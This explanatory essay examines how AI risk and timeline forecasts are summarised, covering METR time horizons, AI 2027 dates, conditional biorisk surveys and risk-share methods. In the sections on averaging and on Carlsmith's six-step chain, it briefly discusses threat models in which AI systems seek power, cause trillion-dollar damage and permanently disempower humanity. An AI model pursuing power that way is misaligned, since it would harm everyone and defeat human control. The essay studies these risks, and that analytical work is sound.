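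The analogy with aliens fails at this last step. Sandberg and colleagues started with uncertainty about the number of civilizations and calculated the probability that it is zero. The economist started with uncertainty about a probability, and turning that into a single probability requires an ordinary mean. A reader of the essay showed that its results rule out an overall risk of 1.6%. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated cases, so the mean must be at least 2.7% even if the risk in all the others is zero.

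The essay presents the 5,000 products as worlds we might be living in, and the rules of probability require an ordinary mean for those. The economist and some readers defended the geometric mean as a good way to pool forecasts. One reader quoted Jaime Sevilla, who usually argues for the geometric mean and knew of two large comparisons in which it had beaten both the ordinary mean and the median. The geometric mean also distinguishes sharply between 99% and 99.99%, which an ordinary mean barely does. This is a reasonable case for using it to combine several people's forecasts of the same event, but not for averaging the 5,000 products.

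Another reader illustrated this with two coins. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. The chance that both coins land heads is either 1% or 49%, so overall it is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Someone who trusted that figure would refuse a bet that wins $80 on two heads and loses $20 otherwise, although the bet earns $5 on average.

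The simulation also mixes different people's answers within a run, a fault that SaferAI avoided by taking every value in a run from one expert. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and another gives each step 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer picks a person separately for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one of the low answers. Keeping each volunteer's six answers together, as a reader suggested, raised the ordinary mean from 9.65% to 17.3%, slightly above the fund's own 15%. The low headline figure therefore depended on the type of average, the mixing of answers, and a few extreme replies. After the economist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

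The essay is right that the spread matters, even though the mean is the probability. In the earlier example, the risk is either 10% or 0.1%, with a mean of 1.09%. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 billion and a precaution that prevents it costs $20 million. At 1.09% the expected loss is $10.9 million, so the precaution is not worth buying. If a study could reveal the true risk, the buyer would take the precaution only when the risk is 10%. That would save an expected $80 million in the one case out of ten where the risk is 10%, so the study is worth up to $8 million. Someone who had heard only "1.09%" could not work this out. The economist therefore urged funders to pay for research into whether the risk is high or low, especially into whether people could contain an AI system that tried to take power.

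That advice assumes that the spread represents something research can discover, and the survey does not establish this. The volunteers gave one number per step, so the spread shows how much they disagreed with each other. A person who thinks the outcome will depend on pure luck might answer 50%, and so might a person who thinks AI will be either easy or nearly impossible to control. Research would help only the second person narrow down the answer.

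### Three dates from one forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, led to the best-known confusion over central estimates of arrival dates. Two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had medians of 2028 and 2031 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then becomes far more capable than people during 2027, and many readers took the title as a prediction that these events would happen that year.

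In January 2026 the AI Futures Project distinguished three figures that a forecaster might quote: the modal year, the median arrival date, and the date a model gives when every input is set to its median. The median usually comes after the mode because arrival dates cannot be in the past but can be very far in the future.

Putting the median of each input into a model often doesn't produce the median date. Suppose AI developers must overcome two obstacles, one after the other, and each will take one, two or six years with equal probability. The median for each is two years, so a model with median inputs gives four years. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is seven. A six-year delay at either obstacle makes the total at least seven years, and the calculation with median inputs leaves out those delays.

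When the project released a new forecasting model around the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the new model's date at median parameters. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. All four treated the date shown on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it was then based on Lifland's parameters and labeled as such. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc. also implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027.

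Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of two to three years. Measuring from 2027 instead overstates the delay as three to four years. Also mistaking Lifland's new median, the start of 2035, for Kokotajlo's would increase it to seven or eight years.

The AI Futures Project called these comparisons wrong but conceded that they were an easy mistake to make. It had not displayed its new modes or its old medians very prominently, so a journalist would have struggled to find matching figures. It later changed the website to show the date from Kokotajlo's parameters by default.

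Two medians may not be comparable, because one can be a model's output and the other an all-things-considered forecast. In January 2026, Lifland's final median for the automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the model's. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because Lifland thought the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

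### What a median of 2030 hides

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord describes the full distribution behind Kokotajlo's median, as it stood in early 2026. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term:

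| Period | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Ord thinks most people who hear "four years" will understand something like three to five. They would miss that Kokotajlo sees a one-in-ten chance of arrival within a year and the same chance of a wait of more than 25 years. They would also probably dismiss the forecaster if the named year passed without the predicted event, although a median leaves a 50% chance of that.

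Some apparent disagreements come from quoting different parts of similar distributions. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says it will more likely take ten or twenty. Ord believes both, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to 100 years for AI that can take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific progress. Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a similarly broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree so much and many are very unsure themselves.

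The case against quoting a single year is convincing, but the case for a very broad distribution is weaker, because expert disagreement is a reason for doubt only until better evidence arrives. A broad distribution can also exclude more than it seems to. Ord's interval begins three years out, around 2029, which leaves less than a 10% chance of an earlier arrival. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The milestones differ somewhat, but a reader who accepted Ord's distribution would still have to reject this forecast or change their mind about Ord's.

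### What the original AI 2027 model held fixed

A wide distribution can still omit important doubts. In 2025 a computational physicist examined the code behind *AI 2027*'s dates and published a long critique. One of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, to the length required for a "superhuman coder". One forecaster put that length at six weeks of human work, while Lifland put it at ten years. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady exponential growth, in which the horizon always takes the same time to double, and another 40% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

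The physicist objected most strongly to the accelerating version, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that 3.65. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting point. Another reader ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

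The simulation varied many inputs at random but used 15 minutes and 10% in every run. The 10% was among the most influential numbers in the model, and little evidence supported it. The published spread of dates therefore left out much of the uncertainty about how fast growth would accelerate, and readers could not see this from the chart.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, accepted some of its points and disputed others about method. A revised model let the 10% vary, and Lifland withdrew one of the arguments for acceleration. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later acknowledged two "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. It is unclear how long a horizon would amount to full automation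 of coding, and people disagree strongly about how much the growth in horizons will accelerate, which leads to vastly different dates. They now give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and some weight to AI companies' revenue.

The critique shows that the original range was too narrow given what the forecasters knew, but not that their dates were too early. The time horizon has since grown faster than its long-run trend, as they expected, but this is weak evidence for one particular curve that goes to infinity.

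### How the forecast moved during 2026

The project's central estimates moved earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One reason for the change was that Kokotajlo concluded from new METR data that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Another was Kokotajlo's judgement, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, that the milestone required a time horizon of one year instead of three. At a steady 4 months per doubling, that lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

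In August the dates became slightly earlier again, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much, mainly because METR found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. They calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration.

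Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the three versions of their own model, the one with Kokotajlo's parameters, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The project treated the surprise as a sign that something in the model was wrong, though it could not say with confidence what. One surprise does not prove that a range was too narrow, since events with a 4% chance do happen, and METR's estimate is itself uncertain.

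In November the project tried several other methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. One simple extrapolation gave July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecasters set its parameters to their medians or allowed for uncertainty in them and took the median date. The spread across methods probably understates the real uncertainty because several of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's estimate.

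The project has also compared events with the original scenario, and whether they were behind or ahead of it depends on the measure. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) concluded that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure is an average over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions was 75%, and their median was 84%. Later data raised the overall figure to about 75%, but by November the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

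### Why METR's intervals widen as AI improves

The project's early forecasts relied on METR's time horizons because few other measures covered so many years of AI progress. To find a model's horizon, METR runs it six times on each of its tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%.

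A time horizon leaves out how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's central estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the model's horizon for 80% success was only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply that the steepness, *k*, is about 0.58. On the same curve, the horizon for 90% success would be about seven minutes. Success half of the time is a low bar for work that has to be reliable, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* about Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon of about 16 hours caused alarm in May 2026.

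The 50% is also an average across tasks with very different success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user's chance of success on a particular task may therefore be close to 0% or 100%.

METR can estimate *h* precisely only if its suite contains many tasks shorter than *h* and many longer. Suppose a model completes three out of five tasks that take people about 16 hours. A 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks runs from about 15% to 95%, so its horizon could be well below 16 hours or far above. With 30 successes out of 50, the interval would be 45% to 74%. As models improve, fewer of the existing tasks are too hard for them, and a few results determine where the curve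 crosses 50%.

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower bound is below it by a factor of 2.4, so reporting only the 12 hours leaves out more uncertainty above the estimate than below it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its ability. METR had likewise attributed the upper bound of more than 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to limited data.

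The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR has done twice in 2026. After the January expansion, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and found that the new figures generally lay within the old intervals. This result is reassuring but not a strong test of those intervals, because the larger suite built on the earlier one and METR used the same method. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues went further, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

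Such intervals also cannot account for undiscovered mistakes. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its published measurements.

### Uncertain points and an uncertain trend

The uncertainty in one model's time horizon differs from the uncertainty in the rate of progress. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have accelerated since 2024. Chance errors in individual points partly cancel out when many models lie along a line, so analysts can know the slope fairly well even if each point is very uncertain.

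If METR's human completion times were all too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. It would be wrong only if that factor grew or shrank with the length of the task, which could happen if, for example, the people METR hired were especially slow on long tasks in unfamiliar code.

A short stretch of data provides much less information about the slope. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. As Lee observes, nobody could tell whether this acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended down to 5 hours, below the central estimate of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. The two models attempted the same tasks, so comparing their results directly would be more precise than the overlap suggests, but it would still not establish a new trend.

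The effect on a forecast depends on how far ahead it looks. At one doubling every 4.3 months, the interval of 5 to 66 hours corresponds to about 16 months of progress. That uncertainty stays the same size however far the forecaster extends the line. Errors in the slope add up with each doubling. Ten doublings would take a 12-hour horizon to about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work:

| Assumption | Time for ten doublings |
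|---|---|
| 4.3 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 28 months |
| 3.7 months each | 37 months |
| 4.3 months each | 43 months |
| 5.1 months each | 51 months |
| 7 months each | 70 months |

The doubling times of 3.7 and 5.1 months are the ends of the 95% credible interval that section 1 took from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moving from one end to the other changes the forecast by 14 months. Switching from steady to accelerating growth changes it by 15 months, and an interval for the doubling time does not include that change. Going back to the long-run trend changes the forecast by more than two years. A reporter who misquotes a doubling time can therefore badly distort a forecast. Newsroom America, for example, gave the doubling time of METR's original chart as four months, when the 2025 paper had said seven.

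In its study of Anthropic, METR tried to measure a change in slope directly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement has a wider range, 1.3 to 3, which makes sense because METR had doubts that the calculation did not cover. Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving faster than on other work.

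Several critics think this last problem undermines the whole series of time horizons. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial and the sample of human workers too small and unrepresentative to support conclusions about AI replacing people. METR's researchers had acknowledged that computers score all the tasks and that few of the tasks punish mistakes. These objections concern what the horizon measures, so they could be correct even if METR knew every point on its chart exactly.

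The November update gives them some support. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on tasks a computer can check, METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Forecasters need this kind of evidence because it comes from actual work. But the growth figures cover one company over four months, and a growth rate estimated over such a short period would need its own wide interval.

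## Conditional findings and shares of total risk

Many published figures about AI risk hold only under a condition, such as an AI system passing a certain test or companies adopting certain safeguards. Conditional estimates let people answer the part of a question they know about. A virologist may be able to judge how much a very capable AI system would help a terrorist without knowing when such a system will exist. But someone summarizing the estimate can easily leave out the condition, which changes what the number means.

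### From a conditional estimate to an overall one

To turn a conditional estimate into an overall risk, an analyst also needs the probability of the condition and the risk if the condition fails. If C stands for the condition and P(harm | C) for the probability of harm given that C holds, then

P(harm) = P(harm | C) × P(C) + P(harm | not C) × P(not C)

Suppose an analyst puts the yearly chance of a disastrous attack at 2% if AI can plan the whole attack and 0.2% if it can't, and gives a 40% chance that it can (all figures are invented). The overall risk is 2% × 0.4 + 0.2% × 0.6, or 0.92%. A reader who remembers the 2% but forgets the condition more than doubles the overall risk. If someone later shows that AI can plan the attack, the analyst's estimate rises to 2%, and anyone who still quotes 0.92% understates the risk by more than half.

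The probability of the condition can be the least certain of the three inputs. If the analyst finds any value from 20% to 70% plausible, the overall risk ranges from 0.56% to 1.46%, even with the other two inputs fixed.

The gap between 2% and 0.2% also doesn't measure how much removing an AI system's ability to plan attacks would reduce the risk. A system that can plan an attack can probably do other dangerous things too, and the 2% includes the risk from those, so much of the danger might remain.

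### Biological risk from language models

The best-known conditional estimates of AI risk come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarizes a 2025 survey about large language models (LLMs) and biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Everyone then repeated the forecast under various assumptions, including 13 about what AI would be able to do. The median expert's answers included these:

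| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts gave the 0.3%, which the institute calls a baseline, as their unconditional forecast. It already includes whatever help from AI they expected by 2028, so it isn't the risk without AI.

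The formula for total probability gives a rough check on these answers. Respondents answered the virology question on the assumption that AI would reach the stated level in early 2026. An expert who put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% under that assumption could give the assumption at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians don't have to satisfy the formula, since a different person may be in the middle for each question. Still, the answers are consistent, because the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

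The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's model o3 had already matched a top team on the test by April 2025. An expert who stood by the conditional forecast should then have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, a fivefold increase from one finding. A reader who had seen only the 0.3% could not have made that adjustment.

Reports of the 0.4% figure also need to state the safeguards it assumes. Companies protect their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. In its longer description, the institute adds that developers must keep the most advanced models closed, so that nobody can download one and remove its protections. The experts thought all these safeguards together would undo about nine-tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%.

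The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 1.5% and then the drop to 0.4% without mentioning the 1.25%. The experts gave the 1.5% for a world in which AI does well on a virology test, and the 0.4% for one in which AI helps novices make influenza. Readers of the abstract will naturally but wrongly conclude that safeguards bring 1.5% down to 0.4%.

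All these figures are medians. The institute's chart of the capability scenarios adds a 95% confidence interval around each median, which shows how much the median might have changed with a different sample of experts. Neither the medians nor the intervals show how widely the experts' estimates varied.

A follow-up survey suggests that they were very far apart. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put nearly the same question to 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, though this version also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 200, far more than the factor of five by which the virology test had moved the 2025 median. The panels were different, so this range can't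 simply be applied to the earlier medians.

Parry and colleagues studied more direct evidence than a written test. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and let about half of them use language models as well as the internet. In groups of about 76, five people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four who also had language models (5.2%). The median forecaster had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group to complete them.

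After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. One finding about AI in 2025 therefore pointed to a much higher risk and another to a slightly lower one. Both can be right, because doing well on a test of virology knowledge is a different condition from helping a beginner in the laboratory. The trial is weak evidence against a modest benefit, since so few people in either group succeeded.

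Parry and colleagues had also asked people to estimate the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models came out differently. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A set of estimates like this is more useful than a single conditional estimate because readers can find the one that best matches the next trial's result.

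Estimates that sound alike can also describe different events. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only epidemics caused by a lone terrorist. Its author estimates that the yearly chance of one might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a separate study of how an attack would be carried out also finds a significant effect. The 0.6% is lower than the Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5%, but this doesn't mean the paper's author is more optimistic, because the institute asked about epidemics from any human cause and assumed a different advance in AI.

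### Dates and delays that depend on a condition

The median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, from the June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, assumes that such AI arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts, gave 2047 under the same assumption. Both groups put the chance of arrival this century at 80%, so the date to remember depends on what a reader wants to know:

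| Year | Experts' chance of arrival by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

By these figures, arrival by 2050 is less likely than not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if we interpolate linearly between the last two rows. Dropping the condition therefore makes the date about seven years later, though this is approximate because it multiplies medians from two separate questions.

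Estimates of delay are usually conditional on a policy. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the AI Futures Project's model this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

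That estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. It doesn't cover a pause in research, which the AI Futures Project recommends, so someone who hears only that a six-week pause gains three days might mistakenly decide that pausing AI is pointless. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two statements are compatible because Amodei was describing how the delay could set Anthropic back in a race, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI will arrive.

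Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimated that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are medians of wide distributions. Lifland made the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

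Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate delays to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the delay is short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The similar results don't independently confirm each other, since both come from the group's model.

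### Chains of conditional steps

Some arguments stack several conditions on top of each other. Carlsmith's case that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 has six steps, and Carlsmith originally gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, acts strategically and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
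| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

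It is hard to estimate a conditional probability as if the earlier steps had really happened. The 40% for humanity losing power applies only to futures in which safe AI has proved difficult to build and AI systems have already done enormous damage. People who answer from their general sense of how likely an AI takeover is will give a much lower number, and so count their doubts about the earlier steps several times.

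Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The forecaster will give 50% for any step considered on its own, and multiplying six of these answers gives 1.6%. The correct figure is nearly 27%, because there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control and, if so, a 53% chance that all six steps happen. Each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the forecaster should give 50% for the first step and, assuming all earlier steps have happened, 82% for the second and about 90% for each of the rest.

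The election forecaster Nate Silver made a well-known estimate of this kind in August 2015. He listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One outcome can't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages has shown some of the strengths needed for the fourth.

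Multiplying the probabilities of steps as if they were independent gives too high a result when one step makes the next less likely. For example, a trillion-dollar accident might frighten governments into shutting down the systems responsible, which would lower the chance that humanity loses power. Conditional answers can account for earlier steps making later ones either more or less likely, provided that people imagine the earlier steps have happened.

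Even a perfectly estimated chain covers only one route to harm. Carlsmith's chain leaves out catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI as a weapon, and anything that happens after 2070. Its product is a minimum for the total risk from AI, so anyone who quotes it as the total has implicitly given every other route a probability of zero. The way an analyst lays out the problem can push the answer in either direction, because adding steps to a chain can only lower its product and adding routes can only raise the total.

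The cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* allow for alternative techniques within a stage. If either of two techniques is enough, SaferAI adds their probabilities and subtracts the product to avoid double-counting cases in which both work. For example, if a fake email works 30% of the time and a stolen password works 20% of the time, and the two are independent, the attacker has a 44% chance of getting in. The method doesn't account for alternatives that nobody has thought of, so an analyst who considered only the email would have estimated 30%.

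An analyst can also list what has to go right instead of what has to go wrong. If safety depends on six independent things that each have an 80% chance of going well, all six go well only 26% of the time, so an analyst who is fairly optimistic about each one still ends up with a 74% chance of failure. This version has the same weakness as Carlsmith's, because a society that handles one danger competently will probably handle the next one better too.

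### Dividing an increase among its causes

After multiplying the estimates for several steps, analysts often want to know which step matters most. They answer this with a risk share, whose size depends on the rule they use to divide the total risk among the steps.

Suppose a hacker has to get into a network and then copy data out of it. Without AI, the chances are 0.1 for getting in and 0.2 for copying the data once inside, so an attack succeeds with probability 0.02. AI raises those chances to 0.2 and 0.6, so the probability of a successful attack rises by 0.10, to 0.12.

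The obvious method is to change one step at a time. With AI used only to get in, the product is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, an increase of 0.02. With AI used only to copy the data, it is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06, an increase of 0.04. These increases add up to 0.06 of the total 0.10. The other 0.04 appears only when both steps improve, because AI then gets more hackers in and also helps more of them copy the data.

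Shapley values, which come from game theory, split that remainder by averaging each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could happen. If the chance of getting in changes before the chance of copying, it adds 0.02 to the product. If it changes afterwards, it adds 0.06, raising the product from 0.06 to 0.12. The average is 0.04, or 40% of the increase. The change in the chance of copying the data adds 0.04 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes second, for an average of 0.06, or 60%.

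The first chance doubled and the second tripled, making their product six times as large. A logarithmic split turns this multiplication into addition, so it assigns log 2 ÷ log 6, about 39%, to getting in and log 3 ÷ log 6, about 61%, to copying. The two rules nearly agree here but can diverge. If one factor doubles and another, such as the number of attacks, grows twentyfold, the doubled factor gets 27% by Shapley averaging and 19% by logarithms.

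Neither rule measures what blocking one kind of help would achieve. If a company kept the chance of getting in at 0.1, the product would fall from 0.12 to 0.06, which removes 60% of the increase. Keeping the chance of copying at 0.2 instead would remove 80%. These figures add up to 140% because either measure also prevents the part of the increase that requires help with both steps. A security team that took the 40% share as the benefit of blocking help with entry would underestimate that benefit.

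### What SaferAI's shares show

SaferAI multiplies four factors to get the expected loss in each scenario. To divide a change in that loss among the factors, it applies Shapley averaging to the logarithm of the loss, which gives the same answer as the logarithmic split.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that no single factor was the main driver across the scenarios. A factor that mattered greatly in one scenario could be negligible in another, or even reduce the loss. In the data-breach scenario, for example, the AI of late 2025 lowered the chance that an attack succeeds but produced one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks. Attempts per attacker never had the largest share. The rationale given by the language model that supplied the estimates was that more attempts bring a greater risk of arrest and need more infrastructure.

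In the estimates that assumed AI could solve the hardest selected tasks, fewer of the shares were extreme. The factors that had dominated did not necessarily become less important, because a factor's share also depends on how much the other factors change. If AI doubles one factor and triples another, the tripled factor has a share of 61%. If more capable AI instead multiplies both by six, that share falls to 50%, even though the factor's own effect has doubled.

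Some of the negative shares probably come from the language model's narrow ranges, which pull down the mean, rather than from any real hindrance to attackers. The split between factors may also be skewed, because in the ransomware scenario the language model's estimates were well below the human experts' for quantities but not for probabilities. If the experts were right and the other scenarios have the same flaw, the published shares give too much weight to the chance of success.

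SaferAI scales the shares so that their sizes, ignoring minus signs, add up to 100%. This makes scenarios easy to compare, but the shares no longer show how much the risk changed. If AI doubles the number of attackers, triples the damage and halves the chance of success, the shares are 28%, 44% and −28%, and the expected loss triples. If AI instead raises the number of attackers by 2% and the damage by 3%, and lowers the chance of success by 2%, the shares are almost the same, but the expected loss grows by only 3%. Readers therefore need the total change in expected loss to judge how much a 44% share matters.

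A share also needs a range, and SaferAI's calculation doesn't produce one because it uses only the mean of each factor. In the hacking example, suppose the analyst's 90% intervals are a 1.3- to 3-fold increase for getting in and a 2- to 4.5-fold increase for copying the data. If the two factors are independent and follow lognormal distributions, the logarithmic share for getting in is 39%, with a 90% interval of about 20% to 55%. The chance that getting in contributes more than copying the data is roughly one in eight.

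Rankings built on shares are just as uncertain. SaferAI also divided the chance of success among the stages of an attack, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. Its executive summary lists running malicious code, doing the final damage and getting in as the three tactics AI helps with most. The detailed results add moving through a network and gaining higher privileges, and show no consistent pattern across scenarios. In some scenarios, the share for getting in is negative. A security team deciding where to spend its budget would need to know how often each tactic ranked first in the simulated runs.

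## Disagreement among forecasters and whether to give a probability at all

Informed people's estimates of the largest risks from AI can differ by a factor of thousands. Some critics conclude that governments should not use such estimates. Others would keep the probability but add measures of how much evidence supports it.

### The spread between people

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures too small to tell from zero on a chart. In *AI existential risk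 probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) cite this spread as a reason for governments not to rely on the numbers.

Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of all answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Few participants changed their minds after months of argument, even though the institute paid for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

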